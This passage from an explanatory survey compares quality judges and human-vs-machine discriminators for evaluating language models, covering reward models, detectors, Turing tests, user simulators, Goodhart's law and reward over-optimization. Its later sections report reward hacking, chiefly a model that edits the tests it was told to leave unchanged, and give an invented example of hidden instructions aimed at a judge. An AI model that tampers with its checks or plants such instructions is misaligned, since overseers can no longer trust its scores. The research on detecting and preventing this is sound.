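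The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a real example. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and DeepMind (2017) described it as no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares it with a second network of the same design trained to predict the moves of human experts. The second network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

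The rules of Go determine who wins, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The evidence about how closely each network's play resembles human play is less direct, because Silver and colleagues did not train a discriminator on the games. They measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played. Even a perfect imitator would often fail to match, because different people choose different moves in the same position. Silver and colleagues suggest only that AlphaGo Zero may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

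Not every difference from human play was a strength. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals hadn't known, but it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn. During training, a discriminator could have used either difference to tell its games from human ones.

The Maia chess models were instead trained to predict the moves of human players at a given level, including their mistakes. If the aim is a realistic practice partner, a move much stronger than players at that level would find counts as an error.

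Changing the human work used as the reference can show whether a model has surpassed the old reference. If the story company's model writes stories that are easy to tell from those of amateurs but hard to tell from those of prize-winning novelists, they plausibly differ from the amateurs' stories because they are better. If they are easy to tell from both, they may be better than both or just different.

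### A judge that favors machine-like style

For text without a verifier, a high quality score may reflect better writing or a judge's preference for how machines write. Developers train *reward models* on people's choices between answers, then use them to score a language model's output during post-training. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) found that the reward models it studied gave higher scores to text from post-trained models than to human text, which fits either explanation.

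A small reward model with no training as a detector could therefore identify machine text. Its AUROC was 92.8% on stories by GPT-4 and 79.0% averaged over stories, news and biomedical text. The bound in the previous section implies that TV is at least 0.62 for the stories, so the best discriminator would be right at least 81% of the time.

Lee and colleagues attribute the scores to the aim of post-training. A language model optimized for human preferences may satisfy them better than human writers do, much as a Go program optimized to win may surpass human players. But the Go program is optimized for its actual target, winning, while a reward model's score only predicts what people would prefer. A language model trained to raise that score might learn whatever style reward models score highly.

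Their other results fit either explanation. The gap between machine and human scores was smaller on biomedical text, which experts had written, than on essays and stories. This could be because GPT-4 and similar models write better than most people but not better than experts. It could also be because post-training affected essays and stories more, as Lee and colleagues suggest, and gave them more of the favored style.

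The next part of their study, which built a better detector, shows what happens when a judge's taste changes and the text doesn't. A reward model gives each text a score r. The predicted chance that people prefer text 1 to text 2 is:

P(text 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Lee and colleagues continued training the reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, and always marked ChatGPT's as preferred. They also had a Llama model rephrase half of each human answer and ranked these mixed texts between the other two. The average AUROC on GPT-4's text rose from 79.0% to 97.9%.

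A developer who used the retrained model as a judge would have seen GPT-4's win rate against human text rise by about 19 points. None of that increase would have come from better writing, because GPT-4's texts were the same before and after the retraining.

An ordinary check of the judge might have missed the change, because Lee and colleagues penalized the reward model during the extra training for changing its scores on samples from its original training data. The retrained model could therefore still agree with people on much of that data while strongly favoring machine text over human text. A judge could learn a similar bias by accident if the better answers in its training data usually had a machine-like style.

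The retrained model also gave GPT-4 Turbo's essays uniformly high scores, while the scores of human essays became more spread out. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because human writers have varied backgrounds, whereas language models share similar training. If so, the judge's preferences and the lack of diversity in GPT-4 Turbo's essays both helped to separate the two sources. A developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the lack of diversity.

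The story company could test its judge by having a model rephrase human stories in its own style while keeping the plots and characters. If the judge preferred the rephrased stories by about the same margin as it preferred Version J's, style alone could explain Version J's advantage. But rephrasing can also repair clumsy sentences, so the company would need readers to judge whether the new wording was better without knowing each story's source. Readers may share part of a judge's preference, as they did in Tutone and colleagues' study, and any shared preference would be a reason to keep Version J even though its stories are easier to tell from human work.

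## Harder to tell from human work but judged worse

Version D, which the story company trained to fool a discriminator, produced the opposite conflict. Its stories were harder to tell from human work than the original model's but won less often. The model may have learned people's mistakes along with their style, or gained a human tone at the expense of content. It may also have a defect that the discriminator misses. If the company wanted an imitation, a lower quality score can be a sign of success. A judge that favors machine-like style can also cause this pattern, because it marks a model down for losing that style.

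### Copied faults

People's faults help a discriminator recognize their work. Suppose 8% of human posts on a forum contain an insult, a model never writes one, and the posts are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.08. If a judge gives 1 point to a polite post and 0 to an insulting one, the model averages 1 and people average 0.92. The quality gap is also 0.08, the largest possible for that TV. Training this model to match the forum therefore lowers its average score by as much as it lowers TV. If the match is perfect, 8% of the model's posts contain an insult and its average falls to 0.92.

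Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, measured how far fine-tuning restores the habits of real social media users. They collected 11,000 human tweets on subjects such as abortion and Brexit, and had GPT-4o write a tweet expressing the same opinion as each one. They repeated this with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 other tweets. For each feature, the table shows how each model's tweets differed from the human ones on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means the model's tweets tended to have more of it.

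| Feature | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Offensive language | −0.11 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning brought most features close to the human level, though the model went from using too many hashtags to too few. Offensive language rose to about the human level. A judge of civility would count that as a small loss, since the difference before fine-tuning was barely above the 0.1 that Dawkins and colleagues treat as meaningful. Emoji use fell, which many readers would welcome.

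The fine-tuned tweets were much harder to identify.

| Discriminator | Accuracy on GPT-4o | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier, retrained for each model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human annotators | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The annotators were 250 people recruited online, who gave about 7,000 verdicts. The fall in their accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). By the end they were only slightly better than chance and GPTZero was no better than chance, but chance-level accuracy doesn't show that the model's tweets match human ones. The retrained classifier was 71.6% accurate, so TV is at least 0.43. A RoBERTa classifier that Dawkins and colleagues had trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets was right about the fine-tuned model's tweets only 50.5% of the time, so a developer who kept the old classifier would have missed that difference.

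In this study, fine-tuning made the tweets more human-like and restored one human fault. Nobody rated the tweets' quality, so the study doesn't show that a judge would have scored them lower overall.

Rudeness may be a stronger clue elsewhere. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate human replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from replies by nine open-weight models. A toxicity score was among its most useful features for nearly every model. The feature ranking doesn't show whether the people or the models were more toxic, but Dawkins and colleagues' results suggest the people were. If so, a model that imitated these users well would have to be ruder than its developers would normally allow.

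### Defects that the discriminator misses

*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* gives a clearer case of a discriminator missing something. Pangram gave the method a perfect score, even though 8.1% of the method's texts contained non-English characters. The May 2026 post is the developer's own account, and other researchers can't repeat the experiment because the method is proprietary.

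If the 100 outputs that Pangram scored were a random sample with the same rate of stray characters, about eight would have contained some. The chance that none did is less than 1 in 4,000. Pangram therefore almost certainly accepted some texts with a defect that any reader would notice, such as a Chinese or Korean word in the middle of an English sentence.

A model judge also compared the method's texts with human ones on five qualities. On the post's scale, where 100 appears to mean that the judge chose the two equally often, coherence scored lowest at 70, followed by relevance to the prompt at 75. Clarity, creativity and depth scored between 82 and 88. Stray characters could explain part of the low coherence score, although Rosmine did not test this.

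The choice of closeness measure can create a conflict, as the ordinary fine-tuned baseline shows. Rosmine ran it at several sampling temperatures and counted two kinds of flaw.

| Source | Texts with non-English characters | Texts with three sentences in a row that start with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Baseline, temperature 0.7 | 1.0% | 53.3% |
| Baseline, temperature 0.8 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
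| Baseline, temperature 0.9 | 9.1% | 29.9% |
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 36.5% | 16.3% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 8.1% | 18.6% |

The baseline's word frequencies were closest to those of human texts at a temperature of 1.0, but the judge preferred its output at 0.7. A developer who relied on word frequencies would have chosen 1.0, where more than a third of the texts contained foreign characters.

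Word-frequency distance is not a discriminator, however. Rosmine calculates it by taking each token's share of all the tokens in the model's texts, m, and its share in the human texts, h:

distance = √Σ(m − h)²

Squaring the differences gives common words most of the influence. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in human texts and 6% in the model's, it adds 0.0001 to the sum. A stray character that makes up 0.01% of the model's tokens and never appears in human texts adds one ten-thousandth as much. At a temperature of 0.8, ten very common tokens, including "the" and "is", accounted for 87% of the baseline's squared distance. Lower temperatures make common words even more common, which raises the distance, while a few foreign characters hardly affect it.

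A real discriminator might not have ranked the temperatures as the word frequencies did. At a temperature of 1.0, a classifier that attributed every text with foreign characters to the model would be right about 68% of the time on equal numbers of human and model texts. At 0.7, a classifier that used only repeated sentence openings would be just as accurate. At 0.9, neither clue alone would give more than 57% accuracy. An optimal discriminator would use many more clues, but these two give no reason to think that text generated at 1.0 was the hardest to tell from human writing. Rosmine's other measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, also placed text from lower temperatures closer to human writing.

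The new method beat its baseline on both the discrepancy and the judge's score. The 14-billion-parameter model's judge score was 0.80, which corresponds to a 40% win rate against human text. The two measures conflict only when a developer considers replacing a general assistant such as GPT 5.4 with this model.

How far the new method falls short of human text depends on the judge. Seven other judges scored the same kind of comparison, and all preferred the new method to the baseline. Their scores for the new method ranged from 41 (GPT 5.5) to 84 (Grok 3 mini), again on a scale where 100 appears to mean an even split. A developer relying on one judge could so conclude either that the model was far behind human writers or that it was fairly close to them.

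One older quality formula, BLEU, did rank the new method below its baseline. BLEU counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference text. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.062 with the baseline to 0.051 with the new method. Rosmine traced the fall to stock phrases, which often match something in the reference. The baseline used "It is a" 520 times, and the new method used it 42 times. The lower score was probably misleading, because BLEU gives credit for the repetition that Rosmine was trying to remove.

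By Rosmine's own account, the method's word frequencies still fail a statistical test for a match with human text, despite Pangram's perfect score.

### Human tone and different content

A reply can sound human and still say something that the person it imitates would not have said. Pagan and colleagues studied this by asking their nine models to write one-sentence replies as particular social media users, whose real replies they already had. They measured detectability with a BERT classifier retrained for each model and set-up. To compare content, they converted the generated and real replies into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the similarity between them. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

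When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Pagan and colleagues then took the least detectable of several set-ups for each model and used it to write 20 replies to every post. From each 20, they made two separate selections, the reply that a second classifier rated most likely to be human and the reply closest in meaning to the real one. The table shows the median similarity to the real reply.

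| Platform | Description of the user only | Most human-sounding of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Choosing the most human-sounding reply usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. But on all three platforms, the chosen replies were less similar in meaning to what the real person had said than replies from the simplest set-up were. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and staying faithful to the content are competing goals.

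The evidence for competition is weaker than the table suggests. The least detectable set-ups already had about the same low similarity before anyone chose among the 20 replies, so choosing seems to have reduced similarity only slightly. The two procedures also picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. If human-sounding replies tended to be the least faithful, the overlap should have been below 5%. The overlap suggests that the two qualities are nearly unrelated within a set of 20. A developer who picks for one therefore misses the chance to improve the other but probably doesn't make it worse.

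The results in the right-hand column also can't be achieved in practice, because the procedure needed the real reply to find the closest one.

Even a perfect imitator would have an imperfect similarity score. A person might answer the same post with a joke one day and a complaint another, so an imitator that varied in the same way would often write a different reply from the one the person actually wrote. As in the perception-distortion trade-off, a model that matches a user's habits may have to give up some similarity to any particular reply. A natural baseline would be the similarity between two replies by the same person to the same post, but people rarely write two.

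Lower similarity may therefore mean that the model is reproducing the user's variety, or that it has stopped responding to the post. Pagan and colleagues raise the second possibility, but similarity can't distinguish it from the first. Their BERT classifier couldn't either, because they trained it to distinguish the models' replies from randomly chosen human messages, without the posts that prompted them.

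A judge who saw each post and rated whether the reply addressed it would provide the missing evidence on relevance. If relevance had stayed the same while similarity fell, the drop would be harmless to a company that wanted lively discussion, but it would still matter to a researcher who wanted to predict what particular people would say.

### When imitation is the goal

Some developers want a model to imitate people convincingly, faults included. In the Turing test, the machine's only task is to seem human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators message a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. They tested two of the models both with basic instructions and with a persona prompt, which told the model to act as an introverted young person who knew internet slang. UC San Diego's *AI Can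 Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the results of the five-minute conversations.

| Model | Chosen as the human, basic instructions | Chosen as the human, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |

Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, in fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. Jones and Bergen did not ask for ratings of helpfulness, but a judge of helpfulness would normally count the first two as faults and rate the answers lower.

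The 73% figure also shows why seeming human and matching humans are different goals. If GPT-4.5 had been indistinguishable from the participants, interrogators would have chosen it 50% of the time. With basic instructions, they identified the person correctly 64% of the time. With the persona, they were right only 27% of the time, so reversing their choices would have identified the person 73% of the time. The persona therefore made GPT-4.5 seem more human than the participants but, at least on this evidence, left it further from matching them than before. Llama moved closer to a match, since the interrogators' accuracy fell from 62% to 44%.

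User simulators are a more practical case. These models play the person in a conversation with an assistant, so that developers can test or train the assistant without recruiting people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual approach, telling an assistant to act as a user, with UserLM-8b, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to predict what real users wrote in about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT.

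| Measure | GPT-4o acting as a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score from Pangram (out of 100) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Variety of words in opening messages (out of 100) | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Assistant's score on the user's tasks | 74.6% | 57.4% | Not measured |

For the last row, GPT-4o was always the assistant, and the simulated user asked for help with a mathematics problem or a short Python program. GPT-4o did worse with UserLM-8b, whose messages were less direct. A developer wants to learn from a simulator how the assistant will perform with actual customers, and a user who explains everything perfectly can hide the assistant's weaknesses. Yet someone who rated the simulators by how smoothly their conversations went would choose the less human-like one.

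But a lower score does not prove the simulation is realistic. UserLM-8b supplied only about 76% of the information the tasks needed, against about 85% for GPT-4o, and it more often added requirements of its own. Some real users also leave out information and add requirements, but a small model may do so by mistake. Naous and colleagues had to add safeguards against noise from UserLM-8b in this experiment. Without results from people attempting the same tasks, nobody can say whether 57.4% is closer to the truth than 74.6%. Pangram's score is limited evidence too, because detectors mostly learn to recognize assistants' writing style, which UserLM-8b never learned.

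A comparison with real people supports the direction of the result, though not its size. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, which tests assistants on customer-service tasks. The simulated users made the tasks easier and inflated the assistants' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

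Researchers can also judge a simulator by its usefulness. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in conversation with different simulators and has people choose between the assistants. This comes close to measuring usefulness directly, so a rude or vague simulator scores well if it produces an assistant that people prefer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites a finding that simulators fine-tuned on human conversations produce better assistants than prompted ones. It adds that fine-tuned simulators are harder to adapt to a new kind of user, which might matter more to some developers than realism.

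Whether the offensive tweets are a fault or a success depends on how the model is used. A company using the fine-tuned model to answer customers would want to remove the insults, but one using it to test a moderation system would need them.

### Why a better assistant can be a worse simulator

Post-training teaches an assistant to write complete, well-organized answers without errors. People asking for help often write incomplete, disorganized messages with errors, because typing takes effort and they may not yet know exactly what they want. *AutoSim* (2026) asked a strong language model to play someone using a search system. The model's messages averaged 37.5 words, while real users' messages averaged 12.8, and a classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.88.

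An assistant model playing a user also tends to slip back into the assistant's role. Naous and colleagues had each simulator ask a multiple-choice question. The other party replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer, which a user who needed help could not have supplied. GPT-4o offered an answer about 61% of the time, the smaller GPT-4o mini about 20%, and UserLM-8b 6%. In another test, the other party suggested a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and UserLM-8b 95% of the time. Going along with a suggestion is often good behavior for an assistant, but a user with a problem to solve is usually more likely to stick to it.

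More training as an assistant can therefore make a model more useful but worse at playing the user. Size alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Naous and colleagues found that the larger simulator was better on every measure when they trained from base models. But when they started from models that already had assistant training, the larger one predicted real users' messages less well, with a perplexity of 27 compared with 18 for the smaller one.

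The evidence supports the claim Naous and colleagues make in the body of their paper, that a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulator. The paper's summary goes further and states that better assistants make worse simulators, but the results for prompted assistants are more mixed. In each of the two pairs that differed in size, the larger model did better on three of six measures and worse on the other three, and some of the differences were tiny. Two pairs can't establish a general rule, and size is only a rough guide to how good an assistant is.

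A model that imitates people poorly can still be a good judge. The model in *AutoSim* that wrote unrealistic messages was good at judging whether search results were relevant. Its relevance judgments ranked a set of search systems in nearly the same order as judgments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. A developer could reasonably keep that model as the judge and use a different one to play the user.

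## When one of the scores was the training target

Version J's win rate rose from 20% to 45% after the story company trained it on a judge's preferences. The rise would be stronger evidence of better stories if the company had trained on something else. Training on a score favors every change that raises it, including changes that exploit the judge's mistakes, so the score can keep rising after the stories have stopped improving. The same is true of Version D and its discriminator. The company tested both versions with a judge and a discriminator that it hadn't used in training, but this helps only if the new ones make different mistakes.

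### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording this idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

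*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together. The table's example of padded answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022). The other examples are invented.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example with a judge | Example with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top-rated of 16 stories is partly good and partly overrated | The most "human" of 16 stories is partly a misclassification |
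| Extremal | Outputs leave the range in which the score was accurate | Some imagery improved the stories the judge learned from, so the model puts a metaphor in every sentence | Human stories were slightly longer than the model's, so the model writes far longer ones than people do |
| Causal | Training changes a feature that accompanied quality without changing quality | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model pads its answers | People in a hurry make typing errors, so the model adds errors to otherwise machine-like text |
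| Adversarial | Someone with different aims manipulates the score | A supplier paid by the judge's score hides instructions to the judge in its stories | A contractor paid for human stories submits machine text disguised by an evasion tool |

An example shows the size of the regressional effect. Suppose a judge's rating is a story's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The company has the model write 16 stories for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating. Its rating will be about 2.5 points above the model's average, but only 1.25 points of this is quality. A new judge with unrelated errors would measure a gain of 1.25 points, while one with identical errors would measure 2.5.

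*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. The company could halve the measured gain and get the right figure. But discounting can't recover the quality lost to the errors. A perfect judge would have picked stories 1.77 points above average.

In this example, the stories still improve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when selecting for high ratings becomes harmful. If the errors in the ratings follow a normal distribution, the effect stays weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, and rating and quality are negatively correlated among the top-rated outputs.

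A judge with a rare but serious fault can cause similar trouble. Suppose it gives full marks to one bad story in 10,000. A developer who checked a hundred stories would probably miss the fault. But Damani and colleagues sampled 200,000 stories in a single training run, eight for each of 25,000 prompts. A run of that size would trigger the fault about 20 times, and each time the training would make similar stories more likely.

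### How far a developer can push a score

*Reward over-optimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues studied it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human opinion. They trained other reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimized a language model against those imperfect copies.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, K, which shows how far the new model has moved from the old one:

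K = average of ln(new probability / old probability), over the new model's outputs

The gold score rose in proportion to the square root of K, then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the result as a gap between proxy and true reward that grows predictably with optimization.

The turning point should depend on how much the proxy learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how. If the proxy learned from M comparisons, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as:

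√(min{ln M, K})

Once K exceeds about ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more training risks over-optimization. Adding comparisons raises the ceiling on gains slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%, and doubling it from its level at 10,000 would take ten thousand trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the gold standard is itself a model judge, so the experiment can't reveal faults that the gold standard shares with the proxies. The proof also assumes that the compared outputs were chosen without any information about their quality. This doesn't hold for a discriminator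 that keeps retraining, because its new examples come from a model that earlier rewards have changed.

### Training on a judge, a discriminator or both

Damani and colleagues' experiment tests both kinds of score as targets, separately and multiplied together. The combined method, which they call VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives an output y to a prompt x this reward:

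reward = V(y) × D(φ(y), x)

V(y) is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. A story passes if the judge prefers it to the human story. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the reference source, and φ(y) is whatever part or summary of the output the discriminator sees. Training repeats five steps:

1. The model writes eight outputs for each of 128 prompts.
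2. The verifier or judge decides which ones pass.
3. The discriminator scores those that pass.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the outputs with above-average rewards for their prompt more likely.
5. The discriminator trains on reference examples and the model's passing outputs.

The table shows the results for stories, repairs of faulty Python programs, and number puzzles whose verifier the model could tamper with.

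| Training signal | Stories | Program repair | Puzzles with a flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or verifier alone | Win rate slightly above the combined method's, but over half the stories ominous | Large gain in correctness, but whole programs rewritten | Tampering in over 96% of answers |
| Discriminator alone | Close to human stories, small gain in win rate | Small edits, no gain in correctness | Little tampering, little gain in accuracy |
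| Both, multiplied | Win rate up from 2% to 22%, close to human stories | Correctness up from 50% to 65%, small edits | Accuracy up from 20% to 60%, tampering in 1% |

A failing output gets no reward, but the model can still give up some correctness to resemble the reference outputs more closely. Its average reward is its pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score of its passing outputs. Against an optimal discriminator, that average score is at most 0.5, reached when the passing outputs match the reference distribution. A model that passes 60% of the time and whose passing outputs match that distribution therefore gets an average reward of 0.30, the same as a model that always passes with an average discriminator score of 0.30.

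Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged stories during training, and GPT-5.5 judged stories afterwards with different instructions. Judge-only training kept its lead under the second judge, so the lead didn't come only from a quirk of the first. But both judges are language models, and they may both score stories highly for qualities that readers don't value.

More than half of the judge-trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A discriminator using only this difference would be right at least 70% of the time. About 30% of the model's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. GPT-5.5's instructions warned against rewarding ornate prose, but the overall win rate doesn't show whether the overwritten stories were among the winners.

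An ominous tone isn't a fault in any one story, but it would be a fault if a customer received twenty ominous stories in a row. Supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity before reward training begins, as it did in Olmo 3. But all the reward-trained story models here started from the same fine-tuned model, so the differences between them came from the rewards.

The discriminator received descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which also judged the stories in training, wrote these descriptions. They covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and included assessments such as whether the plot had holes or seemed clichéd. The discriminator could therefore use some evidence of quality, but training on the discriminator alone raised the win rate only slightly.

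For program repair, the discriminator saw the problem, the faulty program and one proposed repair. If the human repairs all pass their tests and half of the model's fail, a classifier that attributed only the failing programs to the model would be right 75% of the time. An optimal discriminator would use that difference, and training against it would reward correct programs. The real discriminator evidently didn't learn to recognize failures well enough to improve correctness. Damani and colleagues suggest that this is because a small edit is directly visible in the code, while correctness is only implicit.

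### Why a frozen discriminator is easier to exploit

The earlier example of three story endings shows what happens when a discriminator stops learning. People write 50% happy endings, 30% sad and 20% open, and Model A writes 70%, 25% and 5%. The table gives an optimal discriminator's score for each ending, first for Model A and then for a version that writes only open endings.

| Ending | Score when trained on Model A | Score after retraining on the all-open version |
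|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Sad | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Open | 0.80 | 0.17 |

At first, the discriminator rightly rewards open endings, because Model A writes too few. If the discriminator then stays frozen, a model that writes only open endings will earn an average of 0.80, while one that matches the human mix will earn 0.53. Training would therefore push the model past the human mix, toward writing only open endings. If the discriminator is retrained, the score for an open ending falls as the model writes more of them, and reaches 0.5 when the model writes as many as people do.

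Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where they trained small "student" models to imitate the answers of GPT-5-Chat, the "teacher". With a frozen discriminator, a student began writing excessively long answers after about 300 training steps. Some were as long as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. They saw no such failure over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept retraining.

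Retraining can also go wrong if the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. The model may abandon a trick when the discriminator detects it, then return to it once the discriminator no longer does. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues draw half of the model outputs in each discriminator batch from recent ones and half from a random sample of everything the model has produced so far. They also update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the model to learn from. The final accuracy of such a discriminator is therefore a poor measure of detectability, because the researchers trained it partly on old outputs and deliberately limited its updates.

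### A verifier that the model could edit

In the number puzzles, unlike in most of these experiments, we can check which score is closer to the truth. In each puzzle, a model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 by writing (54 / 2) + 29. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It is told to leave the test unchanged, but its reward depends on the test it returns, so it can earn the reward by editing the test. The original test shows whether it solved the puzzle.

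With the verifier alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the tests instead, which earned it a high proxy reward but low true accuracy. With both signals, true accuracy rose to 60%, nearly matching a model trained directly on the original test. In the verifier-only run, the quality score rose as the model's output moved further from the reference, and the quality score was clearly the misleading measure.

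Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing K, the distance from the starting model. Damani and colleagues tried penalties of up to 0.01 times K, but the verifier-trained models still tampered with the test in over 96% of their answers. This is probably because the starting model already produced some answers of this kind, which kept the penalty small. Suppose the starting model edits the test in 1% of its answers. A new version that samples only from those answers has a K of ln 100, or about 4.6, so its penalty is less than 0.05. It gains almost a full point of reward on every puzzle it would otherwise have failed.

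Adding the two rewards also worked less well than multiplying them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and gets a discriminator score of 0.5, while editing the test always succeeds but gets a discriminator score near 0. Adding the rewards gives honest attempts an average of 0.7 and edited tests about 1, so training favors editing. Multiplying them gives averages of 0.1 and nearly 0, so training favors honest attempts. On program repair, where looking human and being correct conflicted less, the two methods performed similarly.

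The demonstrations for the puzzles came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained tampering. A model that imitated them perfectly would have tampered in about 10% of its answers, but VARL's rate was 1%. Tampering rose briefly around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suspect that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the answer. The stored examples may then have kept the discriminator doing so after the model had mostly stopped tampering.

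The result depends on most of the demonstrations being honest. If most had contained tampering, the discriminator would have rewarded it. Damani and colleagues say only that their method can discourage reward hacking when the demonstrations show the desired behavior.

### Length as a shortcut

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The model's stories swung between longer and shorter during training, and they won fewer comparisons with human stories.

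Length is easy for a classifier to learn and easy for a language model to change. Suppose human stories average 700 words and the model's average 400. The discriminator learns to reward longer stories, and the model overshoots to 900. The retrained discriminator then rewards shorter stories, and the model overshoots again. While this continues, the discriminator can tell the two sources apart by length, so training does little to make it learn anything about plot or character. Retraining prevents the model from exploiting one rule forever, but the next rule may also be unrelated to anything readers care about.

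Short descriptions removed most of this shortcut, but they also removed any differences the descriptions didn't mention. Damani and colleagues had therefore in effect decided which kinds of resemblance mattered. They acknowledge that this choice strongly affects what the model learns to match.

### Training on a discriminator alone

A model that matches its reference exactly has the same average quality. Training on a discriminator alone can therefore improve quality if the reference is better than the model and the discriminator detects the differences that make it better. Three methods use this idea with different references.

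Ye and colleagues' method, GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation), uses a stronger model's answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert answers in a method called RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). In RARO, a single model both writes answers and acts as a critic, which compares an expert's answer with the model's and tries to identify the expert's. The table compares these methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers.

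| Method and task | Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Discriminator training | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, 14-billion-parameter student, chat | GPT-4o's score | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 (teacher) |
| RARO, 1.5 billion parameters, puzzles | Accuracy | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% (verifier-trained) |
| RARO, 7 billion parameters, mathematics | Accuracy | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% (verifier-trained) |
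| RARO, 7 billion parameters, poetry | GPT-5's win rate against expert poems | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 50% (equal to experts) |

The GAD student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but its answers were also longer. They averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, a third more than the teacher's 329 and also more than the student's average before training. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so some of the gain may reflect length. The students trained by ordinary fine-tuning gave answers close to the teacher's in length. The 14-billion-parameter one shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower.

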